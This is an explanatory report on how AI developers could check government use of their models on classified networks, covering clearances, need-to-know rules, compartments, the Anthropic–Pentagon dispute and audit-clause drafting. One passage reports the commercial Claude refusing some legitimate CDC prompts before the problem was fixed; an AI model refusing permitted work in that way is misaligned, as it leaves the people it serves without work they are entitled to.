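# Cleared developer staff and contractual audit rights in classified AI programs

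## Why developers lose sight of their models on classified networks

AI developers attach conditions when they sell models to defense and intelligence agencies, but they usually have no way to see whether the agencies follow them. Cleared developer staff and contractual audit rights are two ways developers can learn how a government uses their models on classified networks. Cleared staff are company employees whom a government has found eligible for access to classified information. An audit right is a contract term that lets one party inspect the other's records or conduct for compliance.

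Suppose a contract forbids using a model for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens, and an agency analyst uses it for exactly that. The model runs in a government data center that sends no data back to the developer, so the developer would have to rely on someone to report the breach. The analyst has no reason to report it. The company that runs the servers may never read the prompts, and the company that sold the product to the agency could lose a customer by reporting the breach. The developer could go years without hearing of it, and could meanwhile truthfully tell the public that it knows of no breach.

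### Usage limits

A usage limit is a developer's contract term or policy forbidding certain uses of its model. The limits that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set for the Pentagon are unusually well documented because the two sides went to court over them. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025.) Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. As of January 2026, they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

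In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The judge listed these facts as undisputed.

### Classified networks

US rules sort classified information into three levels by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Agencies also put some of it in compartments, which are open only to people individually admitted to them. The government approves commercial clouds to handle much of the sensitive material that is not classified, and in June 2025 it approved Claude for this too. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers,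 can analyze documents marked Top Secret.

A computer network's classification level depends on the information it holds. Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, and staff move files in and out on media that they check and carry by hand. Others connect to lower-level networks through gateways that inspect each transfer. Neither arrangement allows the continuous usage reports that commercial software often sends its maker.

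The law is a bigger obstacle to building a reporting channel from a classified network to a developer than the lack of a physical connection. When an analyst pastes a Secret report into a prompt, the prompt becomes a Secret document, and the answer probably does too. A log of such prompts is therefore classified, and the government cannot lawfully send it to an engineer who holds no clearance, even if the networks are connected.

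### What drops out along the supply chain

In commercial use, by contrast, a customer who buys directly from a developer opens an account and sends prompts to the developer's own servers. The developer knows who the customer is and can run classifiers, which are programs that score or flag prompts and answers by type of content. On the commercial version of Claude, such safeguards work in real time and sometimes intervene. The customer's terms determine how long the developer keeps the text and which employees may read it.

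On a classified network, several organizations stand between the developer and the user. One is often a prime contractor, which contracts directly with the government and may supply another developer's model inside its own product. The table shows a typical chain and what a developer with no special access loses at each link.

| Link | Part in the deployment | What the developer no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
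| Developer | Trains the model and hands over a finished copy | Nothing, up to the handover |
| Cloud provider | Hosts the copy on servers approved for classified work | Server logs, volume of use, classifier flags |
| Prime contractor | Builds the model into its own product | Account data: which offices and people use the product, and which functions |
| Agency | Approves the model and sets the tasks | Prompts, answers, the purpose of a project |
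| User | Writes the prompt and acts on the answer | What happened afterward |

In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement directly with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million over two years. But Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and the partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, referred to the terms in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The organization that agreed to the policy was therefore not the one that typed the prompts. A developer in that position takes its suspicions to a company that may know little about what analysts do with the product and that depends on the agency for its revenue.

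The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The model does not change after delivery, so to improve it Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement. The cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own tests on each replacement before they approve it. Anthropic answers feedback but neither performs nor supervises those tests.

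Customers report refusals to the developer because they want them fixed, but they have no reason to complain when a model carries out a forbidden task. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model refused some of their prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and fixed it with its partners and the government. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov listed fewer refusals when handling classified information as an improvement. That is sensible for the customer, but it leaves the company with one fewer signal about how its models behave.

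Claude Gov still has a limited monitor on classified networks that records a risk score for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Evidence of a breach might therefore exist on a system that Anthropic cannot reach, though a person with the right clearance and permission perhaps could. That evidence may be weak, because a request to match a list of names against phone records reads the same whether the names belong to foreign agents or to the residents of an American city. To tell the cases apart, someone has to know where the list came from and what the work was for.

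### Who could tell the developer

A developer could learn of a breach in four ways. It could receive technical records, such as logs or risk scores, if the government agreed to release them in some form. Its cleared staff could notice the breach if they were close enough to the work. These staff might include forward-deployed engineers, who work with a customer, often on its premises, to adapt the product to its needs. The developer could also inspect under an audit right. Finally, someone else, such as the agency, the prime contractor, a journalist or a witness in a lawsuit, could disclose how the model was used.

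Disclosure by the agency has at least come up in negotiation. In a court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its two remaining limits. Anthropic would have learned a good deal about sensitive operations from such calls. Michael presented the idea as a demand for a role in approving military decisions, and the Pentagon made it part of its case against the company. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

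A developer cannot count on leaks or lawsuits, and technical records are of little use to it until someone with access is allowed to read them and report back. Cleared staff and inspection are the two arrangements it can negotiate in advance and then use on its own initiative, so the rest of this report focuses on them.

### From the first deployments to the removal of Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, according to the California court's first ruling in the case (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). Claude Gov followed in March 2025. That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving AI models to its whole workforce, and told Anthropic to replace all usage limits with a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits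 but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy. In a signed memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the developer has to determine whether the customer's use was legal, rather than whether it was something a usage limit prohibits. An engineer who has seen all the facts may still be unable to determine that.

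On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label that keeps a vendor out of national security systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and promised cleared staff for it. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

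By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That month Trump set the policy for future contracts in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors. It also directs them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. These terms concern control, so they do not obviously rule out a developer that asks only to see records of use and has no power to shut the system off. But the memorandum gives developers no right to see how their models are used, and it leaves responsibility for lawful use with commanders and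 the heads of agencies.

Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The California court struck down one designation in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one, so the exclusion stands. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates, so Anthropic's lack of access to the deployed model did not clear it of suspicion. The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the administration opposed on November 18, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The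 request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

The removal ran late. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports him saying that everything on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

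On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites several people familiar with the matter, including former defense officials and contractors, who said the department had still been using Claude the week before in intelligence work and in military operations against Iran. They said Claude was part of Maven, where it helped with tasks such as identifying potential targets. The report lists Google, xAI and OpenAI as holders of newer Pentagon contracts.

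Michael's account is hard to reconcile with that of the BBC's sources. Michael was in a position to know but had a deadline to defend, and many of the BBC's several sources spoke anonymously. Part of Maven may have switched early while another part did not. The Pentagon has since confirmed the end of use to a second outlet, in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, so the removal from classified work is probably complete. It is less clear whether the department uses Claude for anything else. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on November 20 whether it was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and went on to exclude supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to the transcript in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

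## How a company and its employees obtain clearances

A developer cannot clear its own employees. In the United States, the government first decides whether the company may have access to classified information and then decides about each employee. In both cases, the access must serve the government's own work. The rule for contractors is the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, 2020). It is meant to protect classified information that companies hold, so a developer that wants cleared staff to check on its customer has to use a procedure designed for a different purpose.

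### Sponsoring and vetting the company

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a sponsor, either the government office that awards the contract or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can put the company forward as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified material. An AI developer's sponsor could be a Pentagon office that wants to use the developer's model or a cleared prime contractor that wants to build the model into its own product.

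A security agency then vets the company. For the Pentagon, this is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It checks that the government has a legitimate need for the company to have access, that the company exists under US law and operates on US territory, and that it has a record of honest and lawful business. DCSA must also judge that the company poses no unacceptable risk to national security, which gives the agency a good deal of discretion. Until it decides, neither the company nor its employees may see anything classified.

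The agency must separately approve a cleared company's safeguards before the company can keep classified material in its offices. A developer without that approval can still have cleared engineers, but they have to handle classified material elsewhere, usually at the customer's site, and cannot lawfully store notes about it at headquarters.

A prime contractor's clearance does not cover the developer whose model it supplies. A contractor may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and the rule specifically bars requests for a subcontractor's employees. A developer that supplies the Pentagon through a partner's platform, as Anthropic did, still needs its own facility clearance if it wants its employees to work inside the classified program.

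The only firm figure for how long this takes a frontier AI developer comes from Anthropic. DCSA granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. Other companies' times may differ, and one with simpler ownership might be cleared faster. Anthropic won a two-year agreement in July 2025. If a developer found a sponsor only on the day it signed an agreement of that length, and vetting again took 18 months, it would have a clearance for only the last six months. DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its sole discretion while it finishes the investigation.

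### Foreign ownership

A developer that has raised money abroad must also disclose its foreign ties on a standard form, the SF 328. The agency then decides whether a foreign interest could use its position to reach classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Loans, contracts and dependence on foreign income count, as well as shareholdings. If the agency finds a problem, the company is ineligible until it adopts a remedy that satisfies the agency. The eCFR text lists several remedies for foreign shareholdings.

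| Position of the foreign investor | Possible remedy | Effect on the company's access |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board passes a resolution that names the investor and certifies that it will get no unauthorized access | None specified |
| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director | No limits |
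| Effectively owns or controls the company | A special security agreement, which leaves the investor a minority voice on the board | Top Secret and some other categories generally need a separate finding that access fits US security interests |
| Effectively owns or controls the company, but gives up its votes | A voting trust or proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the shares | No limits |

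A developer with a minority foreign investor who has no board seat may therefore need little more than a board resolution and an annual certificate. The heavier remedies change who sits on the board. New outside directors, trustees and proxy holders must have had no previous involvement with the company, and the government approves the trustees and proxy holders. In a foreign-controlled developer, the directors best placed to hear about a classified problem could be newcomers who did not help write the usage limits.

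### Leaders who must hold clearances and leaders the board can exclude

Every cleared company must fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the company. eCFR's *Procedures* sets out their duties. The senior management official is accountable for the cleared facility, may not delegate that accountability, and must stay fully informed of the facility's classified operations. The facility security officer manages the day-to-day protection of classified information. A third official runs a program to detect insiders who might leak or steal that information. One person may hold more than one of these posts.

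Managing clearances can be a full-time job. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist to manage each employee's clearance from the first request to the final debriefing, using the Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' systems. The specialist would also take reports of foreign travel and contacts, and stand in for the facility security officer. Anthropic asked for someone who already held a Top Secret clearance, and warned that much of the work would remain manual even with Claude's help.

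Other people with power over the company, such as directors, senior executives and majority owners, go on a list that the agency reviews. The agency can require them to obtain clearances, or it can let the board formally exclude them. A board can exclude someone from all classified information or only from information at a higher level, so an executive might hold a Secret clearance and be excluded from Top Secret work. A board can also exclude an entire company, such as a parent whose subsidiary does the classified work. The board has to adopt set wording for the exclusion and send the agency a copy.

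The board affirms that the excluded person will have no access and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" how the company carries out classified contracts. The second statement is awkward for a developer with usage limits. A careful board might hesitate to make it about an executive who decides whether to keep supplying an agency that the company suspects of a breach, and the agency might insist on clearing her instead. That would help the developer, because she could then at least be eligible to hear classified evidence.

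But a board could easily adopt the standard text without thinking about usage limits, since the rule mainly addresses leaks and mishandled documents. The executive would then keep her authority over the limits but have no access to classified evidence that someone had broken them.

### Clearing employees

Employees go through their own vetting because a facility clearance does not automatically give them access to classified information. The company must first determine that an employee's access is essential to a task under a classified contract. The employee then fills out the SF 86, a long questionnaire about his or her life, and gives fingerprints. A company official reviews the answers for completeness and may not use them for anything else. Investigators check records and interview people where they have concerns, and some agencies also require a polygraph test.

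The security agency, not the employer, decides whether an employee is eligible for a clearance, using government-wide guidelines. Confidential and Secret clearances require the same tier of investigation, and Top Secret requires a more demanding one. The security agency can grant temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, while it completes an investigation. The agency that controls a compartment decides separately who may enter it. Before seeing classified information, an employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government and have a need-to-know, which means the government has decided that the employee requires the information for an authorized task.

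Agencies generally accept one another's investigations, so an engineer who arrives with a current clearance can start much sooner than one who has never held one. A company may also begin the process for a recruit who has accepted a written job offer, if the job starts within 45 days of the clearance. But it must request clearances for as few people as it needs, and the rule bars it from building up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer therefore cannot request clearances for 50 safety researchers in case it later needs them to investigate a breach.

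What counts as a need depends heavily on the contract security classification specification, which the Pentagon issues on form DD 254 and attaches to the contract. It identifies the classified information involved in the work and how the contractor must protect it. The contracting agency makes the final decision on the classification guidance, although the security agency may let the contractor advise on a draft.

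This form could matter as much to a developer as the clearances. If the contract requires a developer only to deliver a finished model, the work may involve no access to prompts or answers, and the company would struggle to show that anyone on its staff needs such access. Repairing faults on the classified network could justify access, but checking whether the customer has kept to the usage limits could do so only if the contract makes it part of the developer's work. A developer that wants cleared staff for oversight should therefore negotiate that task before the agency completes the form. OpenAI, too, can keep its promise of cleared staff for its Pentagon agreement only with the government's cooperation.

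### Who stays outside

Non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The most they can obtain is a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and ends with the program it was for. These authorizations are rare, and are granted only when a specific contract urgently needs a person's unusual skills and no suitable US citizen is readily available. They also exclude all intelligence information, so one would not help a foreign researcher examine how intelligence analysts use a model.

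The government argued in court that Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads the company's public sector business, responded in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's personnel undergo government clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared personnel to develop models for classified environments, according to AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*, which is based on a TechCrunch report.

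Ramasamy was defending his employer and may not know how its rivals staff such work. Even if he is right, clearances do not let the people who build a model see what happens after it is delivered.

US citizens also cannot get access to classified information without a task on a classified contract. At an AI company, this can exclude most of the people who decide the usage limits: policy staff, lawyers, and researchers who study how models fail. They can write a ban on mass surveillance without seeing classified documents, so the company cannot easily claim that their access is essential. Hiring former officials does not solve this, because although their clearances may still be valid, they cannot use them at the company without a task that requires access.

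A developer can most easily clear the staff who install, adapt and repair the product for the customer. They may know the classified system very well but have no authority over the usage limits. The employees who wrote those limits may know exactly which cases they wanted to prevent but, without clearances, never learn that one has occurred. A developer could reduce this gap by training a cleared engineer in the limits or by having a cleared lawyer help draft them. Either option requires fewer clearances than clearing the whole policy team, which is consistent with the rule that clearances be kept to the minimum number.

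### Depending on the customer for access

This arrangement makes a developer depend on the government it wants to audit. When the customer is a Pentagon office, the same department can sponsor the developer, vet it and write the form that defines what its staff need to see. If a prime contractor sponsors the developer instead, some of that dependence shifts to a business partner that has its own reasons to keep the agency happy.

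The government can also terminate a facility clearance administratively, without alleging fault, once the company no longer needs classified information. It can revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information. Or it can temporarily invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts and lets it continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. After termination or revocation, the company must return its classified material to the agency or dispose of it as instructed. A developer whose only evidence of a breach was in a classified file would therefore lose that evidence.

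The rule protects contractors from retaliation when they challenge a decision to classify something. That protection does not obviously extend to complaints that an agency has broken a usage limit. A company can dispute a finding of foreign control through the agency's appeal channels, but an employee cannot appeal when the agency withdraws a temporary clearance.

Going to court might not help much either. The nearest available guide is Anthropic's lawsuits, which concerned its designation as a supply chain risk rather than its clearance. The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and denied it due process, but she also wrote that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security". The appeals court in Washington held that the defense secretary had acted reasonably and had not violated either right,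 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. A developer that lost its clearance after complaining about a breach could make the same constitutional arguments, but it is uncertain whether they would succeed.

One can reasonably argue that all this overstates the danger. Vetting is supposed to establish whether a company and its people can keep secrets, and a company can keep secrets while disagreeing with its customer about almost everything else. Cleared employees still work for the developer, which can ask them to look out for its interests within the law. Anthropic's history supports this view. DCSA granted the company a Top Secret clearance while its usage limits were in force, and the California court found that the Pentagon did not then regard those limits as a sign of a security risk.

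But Anthropic received its clearance before the limits had caused a public fight. When the fight came, the government moved to stop buying from the company, which did not require finding that any cleared employee had mishandled a secret. Losing a contract is probably a more realistic threat to a developer's cleared staff than distorted vetting, because an agency can end the contract or write a narrower specification for the next one. A developer with classified contracts at several agencies would be in a stronger position, because its facility clearance could survive the loss of one customer. Its staff would still lose access to that customer's information, including any they needed to check problems they had begun to suspect.

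## How need-to-know limits what cleared staff may see

Even during a classified contract, cleared staff may see only part of what the customer does with the model. An engineer can hold a Top Secret clearance and work every day on the network where her company's model runs, but still not have permission to read the prompts.

### Three conditions for access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the basic rules. It still governed classification in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees how agencies classify and protect information.

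The order, published on GovInfo, sets three conditions for access: eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. The contractor rule in the eCFR applies the same conditions to company employees through its definition of an "authorized person."

The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific classified information to "perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". A company therefore cannot make this determination for its own staff. Because the determination covers specific information, permission to read one project's sessions does not extend to another project's. The person must require the information, not just find it useful. The function must be governmental, but contractors can qualify by assisting in it.

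*Access to Classified Information*, an older executive order reproduced by vLex, calls for a "demonstrated need-to-know", so someone has to make the case for each employee. On a working network, an official often adds an engineer's name to an access list, and her account then opens some folders and not others. If she has permission to repair a fault, she can probably read the sessions it affected. Browsing other sessions for signs of a breach would go beyond her task, even if her account allowed it.

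### Compartments

Sensitive compartmented information and special access programs both create compartments, and a Top Secret clearance does not by itself give anyone access to either. Sensitive compartmented information is classified intelligence, usually about sources, methods or the analysis based on them, that intelligence agencies handle under separate control systems. A special access program protects a specific class of information with stricter rules than its classification level normally requires.

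Only six officials and their principal deputies may create a special access program, unless the president authorizes someone else. The six are the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security. The director of national intelligence handles programs about intelligence sources, methods and activities, except for military operational, strategic and tactical programs. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it well enough.

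The "government granting authority" decides who is admitted to a compartment, according to Adamo Security's (2020) summary of changes to an earlier contractor manual. That authority may be outside the agency that bought the model. The Information Security Oversight Office described one such case in its response to comments on a rule about foreign-controlled companies. The agency that controls sensitive compartmented information must agree before such a company may see it, even if the agency that vetted the company has already approved.

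Some subjects have further rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a contractor's employee may see classified US cryptographic information only if she is a US citizen with a final eligibility decision and a valid need-to-know. An engineer with temporary eligibility would have to wait for the final decision.

Agencies must also keep the number of people in a special access program "reasonably small". An agency head may limit even the government's own overseer, the Information Security Oversight Office, to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. A developer that wanted three of its own reviewers inside such a program would be asking for more people than that office may be allowed.

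The customer may not be free to share everything in its own compartments. An agency that produces classified information can mark it so that other agencies need its permission before passing it on. If a Pentagon analyst pasted a CIA report marked this way into a prompt, the Pentagon might have to ask the CIA before showing the session to a developer's engineer.

### The private-purpose argument

These rules suggest a simple argument against using cleared staff for oversight. Access must serve a governmental function, but a developer that checks whether a customer has kept to usage limits is protecting its own contract, reputation and principles, which are private interests. Its staff therefore have no need-to-know for that purpose, however trustworthy they are. The company's clearance likewise depends on a government need for it.

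The exceptions to need-to-know strengthen this argument. An agency may waive the requirement for historical researchers, for former presidents and vice presidents, and for people they appointed to senior policy posts, if it first finds in writing that the access is consistent with national security. Criminal defendants and their lawyers may also gain access under the Classified Information Procedures Act, according to the contractor rule in eCFR. The law thus sometimes opens classified information to people pursuing their own ends, but through express provisions for particular groups, which do not include companies that want to check on a customer.

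### Twitter's cleared lawyer

Twitter's lawsuit over surveillance reporting shows unusually well how the government applies need-to-know to a company's own purposes. In April 2014, Twitter sent the government a draft report on the surveillance demands Twitter had received in the second half of 2013. The report covered national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government replied that parts of the draft were classified. Twitter sued, arguing that the ban on publishing them violated the First Amendment.

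The government defended the ban with a classified declaration by an FBI official, which it gave only to the judge. Twitter's lawyers wanted to read the declaration to respond to it. In July 2017 the judge rejected the government's first attempt to win without a trial and ordered it to begin a background investigation of the lawyers. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the order required the government to speed up the clearance of Twitter's lead counsel. The FBI approved him in September 2018.

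He still could not read the declaration. In August 2017 Carl Ghattas, who led the FBI's national security branch, had determined that Twitter's lawyers had no need-to-know. Ghattas wrote that giving them FBI information to help a private plaintiff sue the government "does not serve a governmental function". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Request That the Court Discharge the Order to Show Cause* (2019) repeats this reasoning and adds a supporting declaration from Michael McGarrity, then the branch's acting head.

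McGarrity pointed out that even career officials with clearances cannot see whatever they like. Without questioning the lawyer's honesty, he argued that each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. If cleared private lawyers could get access, he wrote, companies could spread classified information on "topics of their choice" by suing over them. Lawyers also owe duties to their clients that might lead them to push the limits of what they may disclose, and the government cannot monitor a law firm's computers as it can its own employees'.

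At the same time, Attorney General William Barr asserted the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The ACLU of Florida objected that the government could not use the privilege for generic claims, and noted that the judge had earlier called parts of the secret declaration "seemingly boilerplate". But the FBI then gave the judge a much more detailed classified account, and she changed her mind about the case.

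In April 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the government. Its *Order Granting Government's Motion for Summary Judgment* denied Twitter's lawyer access because of national security concerns, "despite counsel's clearance approval". The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023), holding that due process did not entitle Twitter's outside lawyers to classified information. The court recognized that Twitter could not respond to what it did not know, but thought the unclassified versions of the declarations gave the company enough information to argue its case. Courthouse News quotes the court as finding no "general constitutional rule" that lets a party see classified information because it has sued over it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

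The FBI and the Justice Department support the private-purpose argument, and the government won. But the courts did not need to adopt the FBI's reading of "governmental function" to rule as they did. The district judge relied on the danger of disclosure, and the appeals court relied on what due process requires. Twitter's lawyer also had no job to do for the government and wanted the declaration only to argue against it.

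### Making the review part of the government's work

A developer's cleared staff could be in a better position than Twitter's lawyer if their contract gave them a suitable task. Employees of companies that work for the government for profit can still have a need-to-know, because it is defined by the function the employee performs or assists in, whatever her employer gains from it. An agency could therefore make compliance review part of its own work and hire the developer to help.

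Agencies have some reason to want the developer's cleared engineers to review sessions with the model. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and they need some way to find out what their analysts are doing. The engineers know how the model behaves and what a suspicious series of prompts might look like. If they reviewed a sample of sessions and reported to the responsible official, they would be assisting in a governmental function, even though their employer also benefited.

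This reply works best when the usage limit overlaps with the law or the agency's own policy. A review for illegal surveillance of Americans is easy to describe as government work, but this is harder for a review that enforces a limit beyond the law, such as a developer's total ban on some kind of weapon. The agency could still claim an interest in honoring its contracts. An agency that had insisted on "any lawful use" terms, as the Pentagon's January 2026 policy requires, would have no such limit to enforce, though, and could reasonably confine the review to legality.

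Some of the FBI's objections in the Twitter case would also be weaker here. The developer's staff could read sessions on government computers at the customer's site, where security officers can watch what they open. They would have security training and duties under a classified contract, but they would still owe loyalty to a private employer. If the developer chose which sessions they read, the agency might worry, as McGarrity did, about a private party collecting secrets on topics of its choice. Letting the agency draw the sample at random would ease that worry.

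The reply has a drawback for the developer, because the more the review becomes the agency's work, the more the agency controls it. An official could pick the sample, receive the findings and cancel the task. Reviewers who knew of a breach could still need permission to tell anyone else at their company.

### What the contract and the DD 254 would have to say

A clause stating only that the developer "may verify compliance" would probably not be enough, because the agency could treat verification as the company's private business. The contract would have to describe the review as a service the agency is buying. For example, it might require two cleared employees to check 200 random sessions a month against a list of prohibited uses and report suspected breaches to the agency's general counsel.

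The contract should also identify the records that reviewers need. These include prompts and answers, but reviewers would often also need the tasking documents that explain why the analyst made a request, because an innocent request and a forbidden one can look identical. If the contract omitted those documents, an official could let reviewers read every prompt in the sample and still properly refuse to tell them what the prompts were for. On a system like Claude Gov, the contract could also list the stored risk scores, so that reviewers could look first at the sessions the monitor rated most suspicious.

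The DD 254, the form that specifies the classified access a contract requires, has to match the contract. It has separate entries for sensitive compartmented information and special access programs, so a form that covered only ordinary Secret information would not give the reviewers access to any compartment. It should also record where they will work, particularly if the developer is not allowed to store classified material in its own offices. The reviewers would also need guidance on classifying their notes and findings. If the contract described a compliance review but the form provided access only for software repairs, a cautious security officer would probably follow the form.

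When a developer supplies its model through a prime contractor, the prime contractor issues the form for the developer as its subcontractor, but it cannot pass on access that its own contract with the agency does not include. The developer would need the review written into both contracts, and would have to persuade the prime contractor to ask the agency for it.

### Why the government could still refuse a compartment

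A well-drafted audit clause would give the developer's staff a reason to enter a compartment, but the authority that controls the compartment could still refuse. The office that buys the model can agree to a review of its own sessions, but it cannot admit people to a compartment that another authority controls. That authority must decide whether the developer's staff need the specific information, and it could conclude that they don't because a government lawyer who already has access can do the review. That conclusion might be right, but the developer would then depend on the lawyer to find and report any breach.

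The existence of some special access programs is itself secret, so the contract could not list them. The developer might not know that its model runs in such a program, in which case it could not ask for access.

A developer refused access would have little legal recourse. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) quotes the Supreme Court's view that the president's authority over such information comes mainly from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Some have read this as giving the president complete control, though the extent of Congress's power to regulate access is still debated. The developer might have a claim for breach if its contract had promised access. But after the Twitter case, a court seems very unlikely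 to order an agency to open a compartment so that a company can check whether its usage limits are being followed.

The order allows sanctions against officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently create or continue a special access program contrary to its terms. It also allows people outside the government to complain to the Information Security Oversight Office about how agencies apply it. A developer could file such a complaint if it believed that an agency was using a compartment improperly, but it would lack a reason to suspect this if its staff could not enter the compartment.

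### An invented example of partial access

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how useful partial access is. An agency uses a model equally in 20 compartments. The developer's staff may enter 4 of them and review a random 5% of the sessions there. Analysts have run 50 forbidden sessions across the agency.

Suppose first that these 50 sessions are scattered at random. Each has a 20% chance of falling in a compartment that staff may enter, and then a 5% chance of being in the sample, which makes 1% overall. The chance that staff see at least one of the 50 is:

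1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Now suppose that all 50 belong to one project in a single compartment, which could equally be any of the 20. Staff have a 20% chance of being able to enter it. If they can, a 5% sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one forbidden session. The overall chance is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18%

If the project sits in a compartment closed to company staff, the chance is zero, however much they review elsewhere.

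Staff see half a forbidden session on average, whether the sessions are scattered or all in one randomly chosen compartment. Their chance of seeing any is lower when the project is in one compartment, because they usually see none of its sessions and otherwise tend to see two or three. The table shows what happens if the developer negotiates different access.

| Access for staff | Share of all sessions they review | Chance of seeing one if scattered | Chance if all are in one random compartment |
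|---|---|---|---|
| 4 compartments, 5% of sessions in each | 1% | 39% | 18% |
| 4 compartments, every session | 20% | Over 99% | 20% |
| 8 compartments, 2.5% of sessions in each | 1% | 39% | 29% |
| 20 compartments, 1% of sessions in each | 1% | 39% | 39% |

Reading every session in the four open compartments takes 20 times as much work but barely improves the chance of finding a concentrated project. Spreading the original amount of work across all 20 compartments more than doubles that chance. A developer that expects breaches to be concentrated should therefore bargain for access to more compartments before larger samples.

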